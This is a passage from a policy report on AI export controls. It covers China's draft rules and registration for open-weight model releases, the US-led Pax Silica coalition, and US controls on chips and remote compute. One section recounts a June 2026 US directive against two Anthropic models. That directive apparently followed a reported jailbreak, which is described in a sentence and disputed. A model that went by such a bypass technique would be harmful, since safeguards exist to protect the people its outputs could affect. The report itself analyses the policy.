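The ranking test covers strong models below the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is under the limit at 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten. Under the draft, the ranking is based on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A company could in theory wait until newer models pushed its own out of the top ten, and then publish it without a licence if nothing else in the draft applied. The wait might be short, since several strong models appear every few weeks, but it would make the release less valuable to people who download it.

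### What counts as an export

Under the draft, a company exports a technology when it transfers ownership to a foreign entity, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets ownership or actual control of it pass to a foreign party. Products made with a listed technology are generally exempt.

The recent background to the clause on control is the case of Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December the American company Meta announced that it would buy the start-up. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus announced in August that the deal was over. 荣 treats the case as an important reason for the new rules, which would let officials check such a transfer before it happens.

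Two exemptions mean the draft would not affect most users. The first, reported in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), would let companies offer even restricted models abroad through programming interfaces, apps, websites and online software, or as light versions that run on a user's device, without coming under the controls on large models. The second is for technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, so the controls would not apply to them, whatever the model's size.

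The second exemption doesn't cover new open releases. Token Runner points out that the commerce ministry lists these among the exports that can get automatic licences, which officials usually grant to anyone who files the right papers. This procedure is much lighter than ordinary licensing, but the ministry would still get notice of each release and decide what qualifies. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes the easier procedures as being for "eligible" exports. Chinese firms that run their own computing centres overseas and joint research with foreign partners could qualify for similar treatment.

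### Registration, DeepSeek and MiniMax

One part of the new system took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register on the commerce ministry's online system before they export any technology in the draft catalogue. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way, and it lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the best-known Chinese developers, were the first companies known to have registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced on 22 October that both companies had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered for the open release and overseas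 licensing of some of its models. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

Token Runner notes that registration is not a licence, although the phrase about "rights" makes it sound like permission and several headlines used words like "cleared" or "approval". People outside China already used both companies' models, so the companies were not going abroad for the first time. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek. The registrations show how the ministry treats open release. MiniMax registered the release of weights as an export, which it would have had no reason to do if every open-weight model were exempt. The process took less than a week.

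Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the sharing platform Hugging Face on 4 November, nineteen days after registration began, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day. Like K3, the model is well over the size limit. Moonshot doesn't seem to have said whether it registered, but the ministry almost certainly noticed the release of such a prominent model.

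The public consultation ended on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, which would leave the registration duty in force and the licensing rules still a proposal. The previous revision went from draft to final text between January and July 2025. At the same pace, the final AI list would appear in about April 2027. Meanwhile, official enthusiasm for openness continues. On 27 November, People's Daily Online celebrated the release of K3.1 Pro and the access that open models give developing countries, without mentioning the controls.

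### One ministry, three ways to get a Chinese model

Suppose the agriculture ministry of Zambia, a founding member of WAICO, wants a system that answers farmers' questions in Bemba and Nyanja.

It could start with hosted access to Kimi K3, sending each question to Moonshot's servers. The draft's controls on large models would not apply to this access, or to a stronger model that Moonshot kept closed. But Moonshot might have to obey a future order to stop serving foreigners.

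Alternatively, the ministry could download K3's weights and run them in a data centre in Lusaka. The draft would not cover these weights because they are already public. If the ministry later wanted K3's successor, Moonshot would have to complete any registration or licensing before publishing the weights. The Zambians would have nothing to file, and they might never find out if officials in Beijing delayed the release.

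In the last case, the ministry wants to run a model on its own servers that the developer has never published. ERNIE 5.0 is a realistic example, because 荣 describes it as closed and above 2 trillion parameters. The draft covers this deal because Baidu would be deploying a restricted model locally overseas. Baidu would have to register the deal now and obtain a licence once the catalogue takes effect. The proposed shortcut for overseas deployment wouldn't apply, because it is for a Chinese company's own cloud and this model would run on Zambian government servers. If Baidu had trained the model on core data, it couldn't make the deal.

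| How the ministry gets the model | Covered by the draft? | What the Chinese company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | No | Nothing under the controls on large models |
| Weights that are already public | No | Nothing |
| Weights of a future restricted model | Yes, when the developer publishes them | Register now; later get a licence, probably an automatic one |
| Unreleased restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Yes | Register now; later get a licence, possibly an automatic one |
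| Unreleased restricted model on the ministry's servers | Yes | Register now; later get an ordinary licence |

A smaller unreleased model could go onto the ministry's servers without any of this if it was outside the top ten, met none of the other tests and used no sensitive data. Such a model might be good enough for a service that answers farmers' questions.

WAICO membership does not affect any of these outcomes. The reported easier procedures depend on the kind of export, not the destination.

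The example also shows that, apart from open releases, the easiest routes are those in which a Chinese company keeps control of the technology, as with hosted access or its own foreign cloud. Official descriptions of the draft don't mention this pattern. Computing centres follow a similar one. By 荣's account, a Chinese firm would need a licence to supply a complete centre of 10,000 accelerator chips to a customer in the Middle East or South-East Asia, but could qualify for an automatic licence if it built such a centre abroad and kept running it itself. A government would thus face more obstacles to owning advanced Chinese technology than to renting it.

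### Do the controls contradict the pledge?

China's draft export controls, which exempt published models and offer new ones an automatic licence, are consistent with what it has promised on openness. China has not pledged to publish its best models. Its 2025 Action Plan called for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources and for security guidelines in open-source communities, so the government reserved the right to withhold some technology from the start. Xi mentioned openness and controllability together, and WAICO's agreement only commits members to encourage an open-source ecosystem.

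It is also milder than the July talks suggested. Officials had discussed limits on overseas access to advanced models, but they proposed none on hosted access.

The controls are in tension with the reasons Beijing gives for openness. A public good is valuable partly because its supplier can't decide who gets it, and the argument about cut-offs appeals to countries that don't want to depend on a foreign government's permission. Under the draft, every new Chinese model near the frontier would need the Chinese government's permission before its weights were released. Countries could still keep using models whose weights were already published, but a model that was excellent in 2026 may look poor by 2028. A country that wants to keep up would also need later releases, which the Chinese government could stop.

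荣 describes the control list as a source of leverage for China in international talks on AI governance, which is another reason to think that China might restrict open releases. China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026. If they began to bargain over open releases there, other countries could lose access to future models because of a deal that had nothing to do with them. There is no sign of this so far, and China would lose goodwill that its open models have earned.

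Webster's view that Beijing hasn't settled the balance still looks right on the evidence up to early December, although the draft gives Beijing a procedure for deciding case by case. The best test will be how officials handle a model that worries them. Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro by 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. If Chinese companies begin to wait months after a hosted launch to release the weights, or stop publishing their strongest models while still selling access to them, the licences will have become less automatic than the ministry suggests.

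## Pax Silica and the American offer to partner countries

The American offer to partner countries starts with the minerals, electricity, chips and data centres that models need to run, whereas China's rests largely on models that its companies publish. The diplomatic framework for the American offer is Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025. The coalition's founding text doesn't mention open-weight models, and members can expect to buy most of the technology rather than receive it as aid.

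### What the declaration commits governments to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is only about 500 words long. Its signatories agree to encourage partnerships on eight "strategic stacks", or layers of the technology supply chain: software, frontier foundation models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), networks, compute and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport, minerals refining and energy. The more specific commitments are these:

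- to "seek to build and deploy" trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres;
- to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers that follow fair market practices;
- to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping, which means flooding foreign markets with goods at unfairly low prices;
- to cooperate in enforcing their own national policies that protect sensitive technology and infrastructure;
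- to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

The declaration commits no money, sets no targets or deadlines, and creates no secretariat, council or procedure for disputes. It doesn't name China, though American officials have made the same complaints about dumping and dependence against China for years. It doesn't define "trusted" either, so each government can decide which suppliers qualify.

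Because the text is non-binding, a member that signed it and then ordered all its servers from the Chinese company Huawei would break no obligation. The United States is not bound either, and the promise to "endeavor" to provide access gave partner governments no right to an exception when the Commerce Department moved to block foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, the month of the coalition's summit in Washington.

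### From seven signatories to 25

Seven countries signed Pax Silica in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Some accounts list more founders. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which signed later, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven founders.

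| Period | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | 7 |
| Early 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| By early June 2026 | Philippines, Sweden, Finland, Norway | 14 |
| Late June to August 2026 | Ten more countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan; the European Union | 25 |

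Most of the growth came in the week of the June summit. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new countries that week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) named eight of them, including Chile and Panama, which were still due to sign. The Indian news agency IANS then counted 24 member countries in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Those 24 and the EU are the 25 signatories ITIF counted in August. Taiwan also takes part but apparently has not signed.

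The latest firm total is still 25. Lithuania would be next, since its foreign minister said in September that it planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

Pax Silica's members differ greatly from WAICO's. Most are rich, and many have something the AI supply chain needs. When Norway signed, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the coalition, cited its sovereign wealth fund and mineral reserves, according to GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*. None of the 22 countries that press reports named in June is in Africa, which has 13 of WAICO's members. Kazakhstan is on both lists.

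### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed a second, more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. These ten are the coalition's earliest members, so for now they form an inner group. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign within days, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

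Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two kinds of asset that the signatories intend to protect. One is sensitive technology, including software, components and manufacturing knowledge, where theft or acquisition by a hostile party could bring that party a military or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The declaration also proposes five working groups:

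- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in major industries;
- supply chain cooperation;
- secure industrial hubs;
- security and resilience.

Reports of the declaration don't mention open-weight models, but its definition of sensitive technology could affect them. Anyone, including a hostile government, can obtain a published model, so a member could argue that a model with strong hacking capabilities is the kind of software it has agreed to protect. But the signatories agreed to strengthen enforcement of their own national policies, so the declaration would restrict an open release only in a country whose policy already restricts it.

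### The AI Opportunity Statement

The United States also presented a separate statement on AI policy at the June summit, and 35 countries had signed it by August. At least ten of them must therefore have backed the policy without joining the coalition.

MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". According to ITIF, it covers wider access to AI, AI development and use, and digital infrastructure. The statement fits a line Helberg used in a speech reported by New India Abroad, "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation". He also said in that speech that the United States would resist "the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations".

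Neither summary mentions open weights. A government that has promised to avoid strict regulation would find it awkward either to forbid a company to publish a model or to require it to. The statement therefore seems to favour leaving the decision to developers.

### Full-stack packages and the Tech Corps

Partners are supposed to get the technology itself mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which Helberg has called "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as the front end of this effort to spread American technology and contain China's. Carnegie also sees a reversal of policy towards countries like India, which needed a licence to get advanced chips under a Biden administration rule of January 2025.

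President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the programme in July 2025. Under his executive order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" export packages, so called because each one has to include every layer a working AI system needs:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security measures for the models;
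- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming.

In each proposal, companies name the target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal support they want. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments. The successful companies can then seek support from federal agencies, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. They must comply with US export controls and with American rules on who may use the technology.

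The customer pays, perhaps with an American loan, and the contract determines who owns the equipment. Suppose the health ministry of Costa Rica, a member of Pax Silica, wants a system that reads chest X-rays. An American group might offer a data centre near San José with Nvidia chips, a cloud company to run it, a closed model and software for radiologists. Costa Rica could own the building and servers and keep patient records in the country. But the developer would still own the model and could keep its weights encrypted on those servers. The ministry would then have expensive hardware but no model if the contract ended.

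The executive order lists "AI models and systems" without specifying whether they should be open or closed. The same group could therefore install an open-weight model, such as Amazon's Ergo, and Costa Rica could keep using it after the contract ended. Costa Rica would give up some quality, since Ergo trails the best closed models by about six months. A company that earns money from hosted access has little reason to offer an open-weight model unless the customer asks for one.

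The Tech Corps sends volunteers with technical skills to help partner countries use American AI in areas like farming, health and education. The White House announced it at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 as part of the Peace Corps, the US agency that sends volunteers abroad. It shares real capacity with host countries at the American taxpayer's expense. The skills it passes on will be in American products, just as the training that China has promised developing countries may centre on Chinese ones.

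The June summit added a training scheme called the Foundry School, which the State Department is developing with Stanford University, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026). In Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a fellow at the think tank ORF America counts the school among the coalition's few tangible results and would like it to expand to meet demand in developing countries.

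### The fund and the Pax Pass

The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor infrastructure. It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds, and Bean mentions Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala as proposed partners. But Congress controls federal spending, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), an article by a small outlet that works from official records, could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of the money or that the department had spent any.

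The $250 million is small for this industry, even if all of it arrives. By common industry estimates, a large AI data centre costs around $40 billion per gigawatt including chips, so it would pay for about six megawatts. The fund can matter only if it attracts much larger private investments.

The Pax Pass is a customs scheme for goods that AI depends on, due to start in Panama. A company shipping chips or minerals would register the cargo with a digital signature that is hard to forge. Software would compare the shipping records with the customs declaration and estimate the risk. Low-risk cargo would go through faster, leaving inspectors more time for the rest. National customs officers would still make the legal decisions.

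In August the State Department invited bids to build the system, with each award capped at $50 million, and closed applications eight days later. (Bean gives the cost as $50 billion, which must be a slip.) The public listing showed total programme funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times says this discrepancy needs explaining but doesn't prove that the money is missing. By 17 November the outlet had been unable to verify that anyone had won an award.

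The Pax Pass would do little for a country that lacks AI models, but it could help ports and customs services. Bean notes that tracking shipments in real time makes it easier to see where AI chips end up, which would also help the United States enforce its export controls. Bean expects the second phase to include India and some countries outside the coalition, among them Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO. Bureaucracy Times raises two questions that a government would want answered before connecting its customs records: who will see the commercial data, and how a company wrongly marked as risky can get the error corrected.

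### The hub in the Philippines

The coalition's largest physical project is a proposed industrial and data hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell compares its area to 3,000 football fields, or about 4,000 acres. The plans include data centres and factories, and Bean adds minerals processing and final chip packaging. The project appeals to the Philippines because it offers a place in the supply chain, with jobs and investment that a downloaded model couldn't bring.

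According to Maxwell, government estimates put the hub's water use at up to 90 million litres a day. That would supply about 600,000 people at 150 litres each. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Farmers, students and activists say the hub could strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

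Nothing has been built yet, so these are estimates and fears, and the final design could reduce the harm. Hosting infrastructure is also a different benefit from having access to AI. A data centre in Luzon could mostly serve foreign customers. Filipino schools and hospitals would gain computing capacity only if the agreements reserved some for them or the government bought it.

### Washington's case

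American officials' first argument is security of supply. Helberg described the aim as a decentralised supply chain without single points of failure, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. China, for example, refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for many motors and electronic parts. When it restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, some car factories in other countries had to stop production within weeks. No single country can quickly replace a supplier of that size, but a group that includes mineral producers, chip makers and large investors has a better chance.

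The second argument is that AI depends on hardware. Bean calls chips and data centres the backbone of AI and adds the cables, minerals, electricity and water they need. On this view, China's open models solve the easier half of the problem, because a ministry can download Kimi K3 for free but cannot run it without hardware and electricity. This is the strongest point in favour of the American approach, though a country without large data centres can also rent access to an open model.

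The third part of the case is private money. The declaration refers to mobilising "the immense creative and financial power of private industry", and no aid budget could pay for the data centres and power stations that AI requires. But investors expect a return, so they favour countries with cheap energy, minerals or many paying customers. A small, poor country with none of these may attract very little investment.

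Finally, officials promise protection from dependence on China. Bean warns that countries without help could be left behind or choose "less secure AI options". Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, similarly said that true technological sovereignty comes through "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). This makes sense for Israel, which has cybersecurity skills to trade with its partners. A country that only buys technology has much less to bargain with, and a complete American package could replace its dependence on China with dependence on the United States.

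### Budget, enforcement and the price of access

Bean, who supports the coalition, reports that critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. He answers that its looseness is useful because Washington can make a separate agreement with each partner and draw on what that partner does best, such as refining minerals or training engineers. Countries can also join a short declaration quickly, without waiting for a treaty to enter into force, and Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months.

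The lack of formal enforcement matters less because the United States can reward cooperation and withhold technology under its own laws. Helberg confirmed that the State Department, which runs Pax Silica, helps review every export licence for advanced chips. A partner that ignored the declaration would break no rule, but it might worry about getting its next chip order approved. This gives the United States leverage over its partners, which have no comparable way to make it keep its promises.

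The objection about money is harder to answer. Bean writes that officials had not yet announced clear public-private partnerships. He wanted investment deals, mineral purchase agreements or a line in the federal budget by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026. The San Francisco Declaration provided working groups instead. A year is a short time to build a refinery or a chip plant, so the slow start doesn't prove the projects will fail. But a government deciding in early December whether to join would be relying mostly on announcements.

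Chinese state media object to the coalition's purpose. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. Higher costs are plausible, since a second supply chain is usually more expensive than the cheapest existing one, and members are in effect paying the difference as insurance. The charge of exclusion is only partly right. The founding declaration doesn't forbid trade with China, but unlike WAICO's agreement, it has no procedure through which any state can apply to join.

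The remaining criticism is that the United States sells access and calls it sharing. This is a fair criticism of the exports programme, whose packages are commercial products, but not of the Tech Corps or of any aid that reaches the Pax Silica Fund. Buying can also be a good choice, since a hospital may get more from a reliable system with technical support than from free weights that its staff can't run. Much of what China offers is also for sale, including hosted access to its companies' models.

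Price and control matter most to governments that can't afford a package. In the consultations before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Brookings. The American offer can meet that demand if loans are cheap and the partner country keeps something when a contract ends, such as trained staff, servers it owns or an open-weight model. The published terms allow all of this but don't guarantee any of it, so a partner would have to negotiate for it.

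## US export controls and the American debate on open weights

No American export rule stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. The United States aims its controls mainly at the chips that train and run models and, since November 2026, at data centres abroad that rent those chips to Chinese companies. It has restricted access to a finished model only once, for eighteen days in June 2026, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had the power to do so.

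### Chips, rented chips and models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. It can try to control the sale of chips, the remote use of chips, or the models themselves.

The controls on chips date from October 2022 and have the clearest legal basis. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but it has relaxed the rules for slightly older ones. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence to sell China the Nvidia H200 and equivalent chips. Officials now decide case by case. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence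 for advanced chips anywhere in the world.

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country by renting them over the internet. Members of Congress have complained about this for years. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to control remote access, told colleagues that remote access gives China "a real tool to sidestep" US export controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

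Models are the hardest of the three to fit into export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on dangerous content it produces, and on all use of it. He considers weights the best fit, since they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the owner's servers, so a control on them wouldn't affect ordinary users.

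### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control exports of both chips and model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. A few close allies could buy them fairly freely, while most other countries faced caps. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

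It exempted open-weight models of any size. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after its developer has published it. China's draft controls of October 2026 use the same figure of 10^26 operations but cover new open releases, even if officials would usually approve them readily.

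The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The announcement was only a press release, though many accounts treat the rule as having ended then. A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that Commerce had stopped enforcing the rule without repealing it. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026.

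### Why published weights fall outside the rules

The regulations exempt technology and software that is already public, meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on. This includes model weights posted on an open website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Licensing a public file would also be difficult in practice, because an exporter would have to name its recipients and doesn't know who they are.

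In the law behind most US sanctions, Congress barred the president from controlling "informational materials", but according to Harvard Law Review, the export regulations have no equivalent limit. Commerce could therefore try to narrow its own exemption for powerful models. Developers would probably sue on free speech grounds, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

### The directive to Anthropic

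On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told agencies to design a voluntary evaluation scheme, in which developers might give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The section on this scheme explicitly didn't authorise compulsory licensing of model releases, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

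Ten days later, Commerce used a different law to require a licence for two models. In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

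Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick didn't explain the danger in his letter, but both sides soon gave their accounts of it. Reddie reports that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and repair its flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities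 that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

The government published no evidence, so outsiders couldn't easily tell who was right. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 raises the question of why Commerce restricted only one company. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that officials were singling the company out. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

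Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. This restored access for a list of American companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that both models were available again worldwide on 1 July.

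The government also influenced a second release without any legal order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a developer that limited a release in this way at the government's request and called it a short-term step. A company has good reason to agree to such a request when a rival has just lost its best products overnight.

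### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had often sent such letters to stop particular sales of chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in every country.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it against people from every country.

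Both grounds require an export. Under the regulations, a company exports technology by sending it abroad or by releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, and the latter is called a deemed export. A French engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology in this sense. It is much less clear that a Canadian lawyer who types a question into Fable 5 receives it.

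Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown give several reasons to think that such a user receives nothing the law controls:

- The user sees an answer, but never the model's weights, design or source code.
- BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud, without receiving the technology behind it, isn't an export. They were still on its website in June.
- BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.
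- Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, which suggests that its members thought BIS didn't have that power.

The government's best reply is that hosted access can transfer some of the technology over time through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

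Rozenshtein offers another argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might be an export. This could justify controls on particular outputs, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop dangerous outputs, which the two sides disputed.

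If these arguments are right, the order had a strong legal basis as applied to foreigners who handle the weights, but a weak one as applied to ordinary users. No court seems to have decided the point. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, but Commerce withdrew it a week later.

The letter's weak legal basis did little to help Anthropic's customers at the time. The company complied within hours because defying the letter meant risking prosecution, and a court case would have taken far longer than the ban lasted. Commerce could send a similar letter at any time, but it could not have achieved the same result with an open-weight model.

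### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS took a less direct approach to remote use of chips. On 16 November 2026 it filed an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented. The rule came into force three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it in detail.

The new rule came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese firms. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict sales to it. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data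 centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre, wherever it is located, will use them to provide significant compute to companies from certain countries. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. They are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, more than 20 in all. They include China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Sudan, all founding members of WAICO.

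"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could serve a model the size of Kimi K3 to a fair number of users. The limit should therefore prevent the training of leading models but allow modest commercial services.

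The rule adds up the compute in linked data centres that work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but training one large model that way would be slow and difficult. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

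The second main provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS says chips sent to these five countries are more likely than normal to end up somewhere unauthorised. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. The rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries that the United States considers security risks.

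Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil belong to WAICO, but Singapore was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica. It is on the list even though it signed a declaration that promises trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. An American cloud company can now equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can, which will make Singapore's government more dependent on foreign operators.

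The rule avoids the legal question that made the Anthropic letter doubtful. BIS doesn't have to argue that renting out a chip is an export, because it attaches the condition to the chip itself, which was clearly exported. A data centre that breaks the condition risks losing its supply of American chips. However, Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about the legality of data centres that already served Chinese companies remotely are contestable.

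If a data centre in Malaysia wanted to buy 2,000 H100s and rent them all to Moonshot AI, the new control on remote access would apply, whether Moonshot planned to train a model on them or sell access to an existing one. If the data centre instead downloaded Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 and sold access to Malaysian hospitals, that control probably wouldn't apply, because the compute would be for Malaysian customers. A local operator would still need a licence to import the chips.

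The rule leaves published Chinese models alone but makes it harder for their developers to train the next ones. If it works, countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models may find that new ones arrive later or improve more slowly. Chinese companies can still use domestic chips and any American chips Washington licenses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Japan and the Netherlands

American chip controls also depend on allies, because the machines that make advanced chips come largely from a few Dutch, Japanese and American companies. In 2023, Japan began to require licences for exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for some of the advanced chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML. ASML had never shipped its most advanced type to China. Neither country has matched every American restriction, and ABC News reports that bills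 in the US Senate would compel both to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Both have signed the Pax Silica declaration, but it doesn't oblige them to do so.

### Washington's support for open weights

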